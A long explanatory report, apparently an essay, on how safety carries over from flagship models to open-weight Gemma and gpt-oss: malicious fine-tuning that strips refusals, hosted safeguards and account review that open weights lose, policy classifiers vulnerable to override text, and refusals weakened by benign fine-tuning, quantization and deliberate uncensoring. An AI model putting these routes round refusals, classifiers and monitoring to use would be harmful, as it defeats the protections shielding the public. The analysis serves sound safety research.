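A developer can reasonably test a weaker model less. Google's rule of thumb for Gemma 3 was that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. If a flagship can't give serious help with a cyberattack, a model that is worse at everything relevant can't either, so the developer can spend its testing time elsewhere.

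This reasoning fails once the flagship reaches a dangerous level. The open model may still be safe, but the flagship's result is no longer evidence of that. Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber alert suggests Google was already getting close to this point in 2025.

The flagship also has to be stronger than the open model in every dangerous area, and a developer can't assume this when the flagship is older. Gemma 2 solved more of the easy hacking challenges than Gemini 1.0 Ultra but fewer of the medium ones. Open models can overtake old flagships quickly. The largest Gemma 4 scored 80.0 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, about a year after Google reported 74.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the two models were tested on different selections of questions.

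Google also argues from marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. For each of the first three generations, Google predicted that the release would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because more powerful models were already available. An attacker who can choose freely will probably use the strongest model, so publishing a weaker one changes little.

This argument still has some factual support. In June 2026, seven open models ranked above the largest Gemma 4 on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. But all seven have at least 744 billion parameters, while the largest Gemma 4 has 31 billion and takes up about 19 gigabytes when compressed. Someone who can't afford the hardware for the bigger models might get help from Gemma 4 that they couldn't get from those. Arena rankings also measure which answers people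 prefer, so they are weak evidence of how much a model could help with weapons or hacking.

### Why the same tests give less assurance

Google's response to the cyber alert made sense because Google still controlled access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it would do little about weights that people had already downloaded. In its Gemma 3 report, Google says that rigorous risk assessment is needed because releasing weights is irreversible, which is hard to reconcile with choosing a streamlined assessment.

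Outsiders can add tools and training to an open model after release, so testing only the released version doesn't measure how capable an attacker could make it. In one OpenAI test that asks for detailed written answers about biological threats, gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored roughly 20 per cent. After OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than the experts.

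Developers have reason to test closed flagships without their refusals, because those refusals can fail. OpenAI does this, and it had also run some tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. But attackers can retrain an open model at will, which they can't do with a closed one, so giving both the same tests would leave the open model less well tested against the attacks it will face.

### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test

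In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) retrained a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good tools for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They also assumed the attacker couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, and so had a reason to want its weights.

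The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist data and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and that more fine-tuning wouldn't change this.

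The researchers measured the results against the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Google's Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices enough meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, so that they were comparing what the models could do and not how often they refused. They also compared gpt-oss with three open models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

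### What the test found

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the other three. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI reports that SecureBio judged gpt-oss to be below o3 overall in reliability and depth.

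Training for cybersecurity achieved little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference, and the browser rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. The retrained model scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model broke through any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk being caught on a live system.

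OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area. On most biology tests, at least one of three other open models scored close to gpt-oss as released. But gpt-oss did significantly better than all three on a new test built from laboratory procedures that aren't available online. The researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk without greatly advancing what open models could do.

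The study also produced some evidence about data filtering. Besides reusing GPT-4o's filter, OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training, which it hadn't done for o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected o4-mini to do better at biology once they had removed its refusals in the same way, but the two models performed about equally well. Halving some of the biology data apparently did little to reduce dangerous knowledge, although the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reused filter. The finding is consistent with the Deep Ignorance experiments, which removed nearly all the relevant text instead of only part of it.

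### The outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method before release. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as highly urgent.

Some of these changes only clarified the paper, but others improved the test itself. The researchers added training data on finding faults in laboratory procedures, created another test the model couldn't have seen on the same subject, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability.

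OpenAI explained why it had rejected the remaining three urgent recommendations:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| In every test, let the model generate several candidates and pick the best | It had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain |
| Stop using one imperfect laboratory test to set the danger threshold | Removing the test would leave a major gap |
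| Measure how much an open model adds when closed models refuse to help | Closed models rarely refuse the harmless test questions, so the result would reveal little |

The third recommendation bears most directly on the difference between open and closed models. OpenAI's answer is reasonable, but it reveals a limitation of the whole study. Most of the tests used harmless questions that require skills similar to those a weapon maker would need. A closed model will often answer such questions while refusing the dangerous task. These tests can therefore understate what someone gains by switching from a closed model to an open one that doesn't refuse. The model card doesn't discuss the eight less urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down.

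The review took place before the release, but the wider public had no chance to comment beforehand. OpenAI's page presenting the study, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, is dated 5 August 2025, the day the weights became public, so any reader who found a serious mistake would have been too late to stop the release.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of undiscovered flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers have got more out of models by dividing work among several agents. They also didn't try further pre-training on the documents that had been filtered out, which might have restored some missing knowledge.

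Another shortcut probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The researchers retrained gpt-oss to strengthen it but didn't do the same for the other open models. This makes their finding of a small marginal risk more convincing, but it doesn't settle whether a better-equipped attacker could push gpt-oss over the High threshold.

### Does the 2025 comparison still hold?

For gpt-oss, the comparison with other open models has probably become more reassuring, because its weights haven't changed while rival open models have improved. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers see China's open-weight models closing the capability gap with the United States. An attacker could now use one of these newer models to write better training data for gpt-oss, an attack OpenAI couldn't have tested in 2025, but starting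 from the newer model would usually be easier.

The comparison with o3 is a poor guide for future releases. Scoring below o3 was reassuring because OpenAI had rated o3 below High. Even then, o3 wasn't OpenAI's most worrying model in biology, since the company had begun treating its ChatGPT agent as High about three weeks before it released gpt-oss. Closed models have since become much more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. An open model could be much weaker than Astra and still be dangerous, so its developer would have to test it against the thresholds directly.

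Comparing each new open model with existing ones has a similar weakness, because small increases can add up. Suppose five releases in a row each score 3 points higher than the best open model before them on a test of hacking. Each developer could truthfully say its release added little, but together the releases would have raised the best score by 15 points. Wallace and colleagues warn that small steps could bring open models to High or Critical levels without any clear jump. They recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

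OpenAI's researchers also hoped that other developers would find their malicious fine-tuning method useful. In the two lineages considered here, nobody has published a repeat of the test. OpenAI hasn't released another main open-weight model to try it on, and Google's report on Gemma 4 describes no such test. The largest Gemma 4 is about as capable as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI did test this way. It scored 84.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, while gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, Gemma 4 scored 19.5 per cent and gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9. In competitive programming, gpt-oss-120b had the higher rating, 2463 to 2150. The two companies ran these tests separately, so small differences mean little, but the scores give no reason to think that Gemma 4 needs a malicious fine-tuning test less than gpt-oss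 did.

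## Which of the flagship's protections cannot be released with the weights?

Even a well-tested flagship sometimes complies with harmful requests, so OpenAI and Google add system-level safeguards to their hosted models. Someone who downloads an open model gets its trained refusals but has to supply any system-level safeguards themselves.

### One harmful request on two computers

Suppose someone asks GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI released in September 2026, for a program that will break into a hospital's patient records. OpenAI described several layers of protection just before the launch. Classifiers first check for abuse, partly by reading the model's internal activity as it processes the request. If they raise no alarm, Astra may still refuse because of its training. It refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor,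 GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra complies, classifiers can still stop the answer.

OpenAI also looks for misuse across conversations and makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. If an attacker finds a new jailbreak, a round-the-clock response programme can investigate it and fix the service for everyone.

The same person could send the request to gpt-oss on their own computer. The model may well refuse, but no other safeguard would block the request, and OpenAI would never learn of the attempt.

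| Stage | Flagship on OpenAI's servers | gpt-oss on a private computer |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Classifiers check it | No check, unless the owner adds one |
| The model responds | Trained refusals, stricter for higher-risk accounts | Trained refusals only |
| The answer comes out | Classifiers can stop it | No check, unless the owner adds one |
| The user keeps trying | OpenAI can link the attempts and withdraw access | OpenAI has no account to review |
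| Someone finds a new jailbreak | OpenAI can correct the service for everyone | The owner can ignore any correction |

Google describes similar protections for its hosted models in *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement. Automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, including attempts to get round safety protections. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders, who can appeal.

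An open model can have some of this protection too if its developer hosts it. People who use Gemma 4 through Google's API have to follow the API's terms and Google's prohibited use policy, according to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*. Google doesn't supervise people who run the same weights on a laptop.

Published safety scores often leave these layers out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran its main content and jailbreak tests on the model without system-level safeguards. Google also tested Gemma 4 without filters. Comparing these scores can help show how much of the safety training carried over, but it doesn't account for the protections the open model lost entirely.

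### What the open model loses

Losing account review may matter more than losing any single filter. Suppose each new disguise for a harmful request has a 10 per cent chance of working. If the company closes an attacker's account after three attempts, the attacker has a 27 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.9³). An attacker running the open model on a private computer can try 20 disguises, with an 88 per cent chance that at least one works, and can keep trying if none do. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. A banned attacker can also open another account, but doing so takes time and gives the company more evidence.

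The developer also can no longer adjust its safeguards as it learns how people use the model. OpenAI often launches hosted models with strict policies and adjusts them as it understands the risks better. With gpt-oss, it had to settle the default behaviour before release. OpenAI notes that it can't add protections or revoke access once attackers have the weights. The systems around gpt-oss belong to other people, which is why OpenAI published a model card rather than a system card.

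Developers who release a model's weights also lose control over who sees its reasoning. OpenAI shows users of its flagships only a summary of the reasoning. Its own monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop an agent that exceeds its authority. gpt-oss puts its reasoning in one labelled channel and its final answer in another, but the labels only mark which text an application should display. Anyone who runs the model can read both channels, including any harmful details in the reasoning. Anyone who runs Gemma 4 can read its reasoning just as easily, and can turn the reasoning on or off.

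### ShieldGemma

Google and OpenAI both publish separate classifiers that can replace some of the lost filtering. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents Google's text classifiers, which are versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. A deployer, meaning a person or company that puts a model into use, gives ShieldGemma a user's message or a model's reply, together with the definition of one kind of harm. The prompt asks whether the text violates the definition. The deployer's software then calculates a score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token:

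score = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

In its tests, Google set T to 1 and α to 0. If "Yes" has a probability of 60 per cent and "No" 20 per cent, the score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Raising α to 0.1 would move the score closer to 0.5, to 0.70. The software can repeat this for each kind of harm and block the text if the highest score passes a threshold. A children's app might set the threshold at 0.3 and a tool for crime novelists at 0.9.

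Google used its flagship, Gemini, by default to generate the synthetic examples that make up most of the data for the ShieldGemma filter. It selected 15,000 examples, had three people label each one, and kept 10,500 for training.

ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence and obscenity. None of its definitions mentions hacking, so a deployer who wanted to catch the hospital request would probably have to write a new definition.

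On Google's own test of model replies, the 9-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 75.3 per cent, while GPT-4 scored 71.3 without special training. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. A score of 75 could mean that the classifier misses a quarter of the harmful replies and that a quarter of the replies it flags are harmless. Google reports F1 at the best threshold, so a deployer who has to choose a threshold in advance may get a lower score.

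Zeng and colleagues warn that ShieldGemma may be too cautious and may miss harm that depends on cultural context. Its classification of a text can also change when only the group mentioned is changed.

ShieldGemma 2 does the same job for images. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, it is a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fine-tuned to detect sexual, dangerous and violent images. On Google's internal tests, its F1 scores for these categories were 88.6, 93.7 and 85.0 per cent, 5 to 10 points higher than the ordinary Gemma 3 of that size. Each test had only about 500 examples, and Google warns that results depend heavily on how the deployer words the policy. Neither version of ShieldGemma accepts audio, though three of the Gemma 4 models do.

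### gpt-oss-safeguard and the Safety Reasoner

A conventional classifier learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so the developer has to retrain it when the policy changes. gpt-oss-safeguard instead receives a written policy along with the text to judge, reasons about how the policy applies and gives a verdict. A deployer can change the rules by editing the policy. For example, a gaming forum could write a policy that bans posts about cheating, and a shopping site could write one that bans fake reviews.

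OpenAI developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. On subjects such as biology, small, fast classifiers first pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then examines it more carefully. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and can block them in real time. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16 per cent of its total computing for safety reasoning.

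OpenAI released the method with gpt-oss-safeguard, but not Safety Reasoner itself. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares gpt-oss-safeguard with Safety Reasoner on an internal test that applies several policies to each text. A model gets credit for a text only if it is right under every policy.

| Model | Texts judged correctly under every policy (%) |
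|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | 43.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 |

These scores understate how accurate the models are on individual policies, because a model that is right about each policy 90 per cent of the time will be right about all of five independent policies only 59 per cent of the time. The table also gives an unusually direct measure of inheritance. Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 13.8 points, closing 70 per cent of the gap between it and Safety Reasoner, while the smaller model closed 57 per cent of its gap.

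Google and OpenAI also tested their classifiers on the same two public datasets, one that OpenAI published in 2022 and one called ToxicChat.

| Classifier | OpenAI's 2022 set, F1 (%) | ToxicChat, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 81.2 | 70.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 82.1 | 69.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 80.5 | 72.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9 | 79.3 |
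| Safety Reasoner | 82.8 | 81.3 |

The companies used different instructions and scoring methods, so small differences between their classifiers' scores mean little. Within each family, the largest model is at most slightly better than the smallest, so deployers with modest hardware lose little by using the smallest.

The outside evidence is less favourable. *SafePro* (2026), a test of harmful instructions to AI agents in professional settings, found that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did much better than Qwen3Guard, a classifier with a fixed policy, but that general-purpose models prompted to act as judges did much better than either. A deployer who can afford to run a large general-purpose model may therefore not need a specialised one. Other developers' classifiers are also available. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists Mistral's Shieldstral, which has only 3 billion parameters and also applies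 a policy given in the prompt.

OpenAI acknowledges two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and the model is too slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI's solution is to run fast classifiers first, but the release doesn't include them.

A classifier may also be vulnerable to the hostile text it reads, which can include instructions to mark the text as safe. When OpenAI tested whether users could override the system message, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 63.9 per cent for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI considers this less important because users shouldn't chat with the classifier directly. The test didn't involve classification, but a deployer should try similar attacks before relying on the model.

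Even a perfect classifier would protect only systems whose owners choose to run it. It can help a company stop its customers from misusing gpt-oss, but someone who runs the model themselves to plan a crime can leave the classifier out.

### Who is responsible after release

Google leaves most of the remaining work to deployers. Its *Intended Use Statement* describes Gemma as "not a finished product" and makes users responsible for deploying it legally and safely. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, encourages developers to add content safeguards suited to their product but doesn't require them to.

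Google publishes the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance, datasets and tools that includes ShieldGemma. OpenAI worked on gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, an organisation that set up a community for sharing open safety tools and advice. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* commits Google to "monitoring downstream model usage" without explaining how. Google can study public variants and reports of misuse, but it can't see how people use the models on private computers.

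It is unclear how many deployers use these substitutes. Google's and OpenAI's main documents on the models give no figure. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, recorded about 800,000 downloads in one month for the pre-trained version of the largest Gemma 4, but download counts don't show what filters people put around the model.

### From Gemma's own terms to Apache 2.0

Google used to control Gemma by contract as well. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which dates from the first release, forbids people to use Gemma, or let others use it, for dangerous, illegal or malicious activities. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover earlier generations, require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to pass on these restrictions too. Derivatives include models trained on Gemma's output to perform similarly. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise",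 and users must delete every copy if it terminates their licence.

Gemma 4 was the first Gemma generation that Google released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Google says the change lets developers build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". OpenAI chose the same licence for gpt-oss but added a separate usage policy.

The change in terms probably makes little difference to a determined attacker, who would have ignored the old ones. It matters more for identifiable companies, because Google can no longer use those terms to stop a business that builds something harmful but legal on Gemma 4. The ShieldGemma 2 filter is still subject to Google's prohibited use policy, so it has more restrictions on its use than Gemma 4, the newest model it might protect.

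For hosted products, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans many of the same things as the old Gemma policy, such as material that sexually exploits children and help with illegal activities. The main difference is that Google can observe violations of the hosted policy on its own servers and suspend the account.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its original developer. The developer must publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. It must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the model has a free and open-source licence and poses no systemic risk. If a model does pose a systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft and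 attack.

Someone who modifies an open model rarely takes on these duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier generally counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. For gpt-oss-120b, a third would be about 700,000 hours on H100 chips, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. A company that builds a product on the model may have other duties under the Act, depending on what the product does.

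### The safety benefits of local control

The monitoring that protects a hosted flagship requires the developer's systems, and sometimes its staff, to examine what people write. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes may have good reason to avoid that. Google advertises Gemma 4's "local, private execution", and OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost can be obstacles.

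Outsiders can also inspect an open model more closely. Several experiments described earlier required access to the weights, including those that measured refusal directions and those that retrained models to see whether their safety lasted. OpenAI hopes that gpt-oss's visible chain of thought will help researchers study how to monitor a model's reasoning. Researchers can't do the same work on a flagship if they see only its answers and a summary of its reasoning.

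A deployer can also build safeguards that suit its users better than those of a general service. It can write its own policy for gpt-oss-safeguard or fine-tune gpt-oss to resist jailbreaks it has encountered. Hosted safeguards have to serve everyone, and OpenAI expects Astra's to slow, pause or stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. A hospital's security team could avoid such interruptions by running an open model on its own machines, but it would have to accept a less capable model and maintain the safeguards itself.

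## Does the inherited safety survive later modification?

Companies and individuals often run a model that differs from the one the developer tested. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traced downloads on Hugging Face and attributed 21 per cent to fine-tuned versions of other models, 16 per cent to models with continued pre-training and 4 per cent to compressed copies.

Modification can weaken refusals by accident, as when a company trains a model for customer service and doesn't notice that it has become easier to misuse. Other people remove refusals on purpose, and a defence that prevents accidental weakening may not stop them.

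### Harmless data, weaker refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. One of these datasets, Alpaca, pairs ordinary requests with helpful answers, much like the Dolly data in the distillation experiments.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested newer models on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight chat models on each of five harmless datasets. Three contained general instructions or programming requests (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), and two contained narrower tasks, school mathematics and medical exam questions. Each run used 1,600 examples and LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added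 weights. They ran each combination with three random seeds, then gave each model 288 harmful requests. They counted refusals as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled before (%) | Runs that weakened refusals | Fulfilled after those runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0 |
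| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 7 of 15 | 13.2–35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9 |

Gemma kept more of its safety than most models, but its worst run still raised the number of harmful requests it fulfilled from about 21 to 68. After its other 11 runs, it fulfilled between 1.7 and 15.3 per cent of them, so some training made it slightly safer. Training all of a model's weights reduced safety more than LoRA did. After this kind of training on the three instruction datasets, Llama fulfilled 53.5 to 84.4 per cent of the requests.

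The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of training data. Alpaca weakened refusals in every LoRA run on the seven main models, while the mathematics problems did so only in OLMo. When asked how to rob a bank, the Llama model trained on Alpaca began "1. Plan the heist", while the one trained on mathematics refused. Results also varied by chance, with runs that differed only in their random seed ending up as much as 26 points apart.

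Mathematics data isn't always this harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that mathematics training substantially reduced safety in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama-3.1-8B, the same Llama that kept its refusals in the larger study. The two studies used different training settings and tests, so a company can't assume a dataset is safe just because another team trained on it without trouble.

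None of these experiments included gpt-oss, and Cao and colleagues exclude models that reason before answering from their conclusions about behaviour. The closest published evidence is that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is weaker at resisting users who try to override the system message. That finding concerns the instruction hierarchy, not refusals of harmful requests.

Training on a few harmless examples can make a model much less safe. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), He and colleagues selected the 100 harmless examples they expected to be most damaging, and training on these raised the attack success rate to more than 70 per cent. Training on 100 random examples from the same data raised it to only 13 per cent. Removing the most damaging examples could therefore protect a model with little loss of training data, but a toxicity filter won't find them.

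### How shallow is safety training?

One popular explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. A model usually continues as it began, refusing after "I can't" and helping after the first item of a list. If so, training on Alpaca could undo refusals just by teaching the model to start answering straight away.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 almost never fulfilled a set of harmful requests when it wrote the whole answer itself. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, a judge model marked 18.0 per cent of the replies as harmful. The opening clearly affects whether the model complies, but most replies still stopped short of harmful content. The judge missed some harm that human labelling caught, so the true share was probably higher.

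Cao and colleagues looked inside their models to see what harmless training had changed. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions and measured how far apart it placed the two kinds of request:

separation = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / typical spread of scores within each kind

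At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model kept 97 to 113 per cent of the original separation, including models that fulfilled most harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38 per cent, while the others kept 87 per cent. In the weakened models, the gap between the averages had shrunk to 53 per cent of its original size and the spread had grown by a factor of 1.30. Together, these two changes would reduce the separation to 41 per cent (0.53 / 1.30), which accounts for nearly all of the drop.

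The models thus still carried the information that a request was harmful but acted on it less. This fits the idea of shallow safety training, but two findings complicate it. In five of the eight models, the change was visible by the middle layers of the network, so it involved more than the choice of a first word. A new probe trained on each weakened model recovered only 67 per cent of the separation before the answer, so some information there had been lost. A probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds, and the researchers don't claim that the change caused the weaker refusals.

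Another version of the explanation is that safety occupies a small, separate part of the weights, which a developer could protect while training the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found evidence against this in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared the weights before and after safety training to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics mixed with 20 per cent harmful data and removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. If the directions affected only safety, this should have reduced harmfulness and left mathematical ability intact. Instead, both fell together, and ability fell faster than when the researchers removed random directions.

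*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a seemingly different conclusion, that refusal behaviour resides mainly in the middle of the network and in its MLP layers, which process each token separately. Both findings could be right, since layers that matter a lot for refusals may also be needed for other tasks. Freezing them would then protect the refusals but limit what the model could learn.

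*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gives another explanation, which doesn't depend on where safety is stored. It describes an "elasticity" effect, in which further training pulls a model back towards its pre-training behaviour because the model was trained on so much more data at that stage.

### Compression and merging

People who run models on phones and laptops usually use quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the space. The quality of such a copy's writing is easy to check but is a poor guide to its safety.

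Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and numerical format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten combinations, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers held roughly steady or improved. The largest drop was in a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Seven of the ten combinations used AWQ or GPTQ, both 4-bit methods. With Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, no refusal rate changed by more than 3 points when scored by a judge model.

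Compression can also make a model more cautious. In Kaya's study, a 3-billion-parameter Llama fulfilled 45.0 per cent of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5, by contrast, produced harmful content more often at 4 bits when given the start of a compliant answer, 24.2 per cent of the time, up from 18.0 per cent.

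Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights produced an average change close to zero, while reversing the sign of the original errors reversed the effect. The effect therefore depends on exactly how each weight is rounded, and the number of bits isn't enough to predict it.

Google publishes its own compressed versions of Gemma. The largest Gemma 3 shrinks from 54 to about 14 gigabytes in the smallest format. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google typically fine-tuned each compressed version for 5,000 steps, using the original model's token probabilities as the target. This distills the model into a compressed copy of itself, which should help preserve refusals. But the safety sections of this report and of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* don't mention separate tests of the compressed versions.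 Such tests matter more for Gemma 4's phone versions, which store some weights in only 2 bits. Three of the six 2-bit models in Kadadekar's study failed its checks for deployment, although those models weren't retrained to make up for the rounding.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI avoided part of the problem by post-training the model with most of its weights already in a 4-bit format. Outsiders still convert the model to other formats, and those copies need their own tests.

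There is less evidence about merging, which combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists it among the changes known to impair safety but gives no figures. Merging can't always be harmful, since one of the methods Google adapted for Gemma 3's post-training merges several versions of the same model. The effect on safety probably depends largely on whether all the merged models still refuse harmful requests.

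### Deliberate removal and the copies in circulation

People who have a model's weights can also deliberately remove its refusals, and no current open model reliably prevents this. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals almost to zero in OpenAI's worst-case test.

The best recent count of such models is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which used an AI model to categorise models and datasets published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers found 12,360 entries connected with removing safeguards: 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Gemma accounted for 17 per cent of the entries based on identifiable Western models.

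*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the same site. The two studies used different search methods and covered different periods, so their totals don't show how fast the number is growing. Both found thousands of modified models, a small share of everything on the site.

Deleting a modified model doesn't remove its copies from circulation. 10a Labs found that originals had been repackaged an average of 2.4 times each, often by people unconnected with their makers. Three accounts had published 52 per cent of the compressed copies.

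These figures don't measure harm. Of 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models, 10a Labs classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A novelist may want a model that will write a convincing murderer, and a security team may need one that will analyse an attack. Casper and colleagues consider the freedom to adapt models without central control key to the benefits of releasing weights, because it supports research and spreads power more widely.

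Standard tests can also count a useful answer as a safety failure. One of the harmful requests Cao and colleagues used was for tools that collect email addresses, which could help a spammer or a journalist. A deployer could reasonably decide that its users should get an answer. Losing refusals by accident is harder to defend on these grounds, because the deployer hasn't chosen which ones to give up and may not know that any are gone.

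### Training a model to resist tampering

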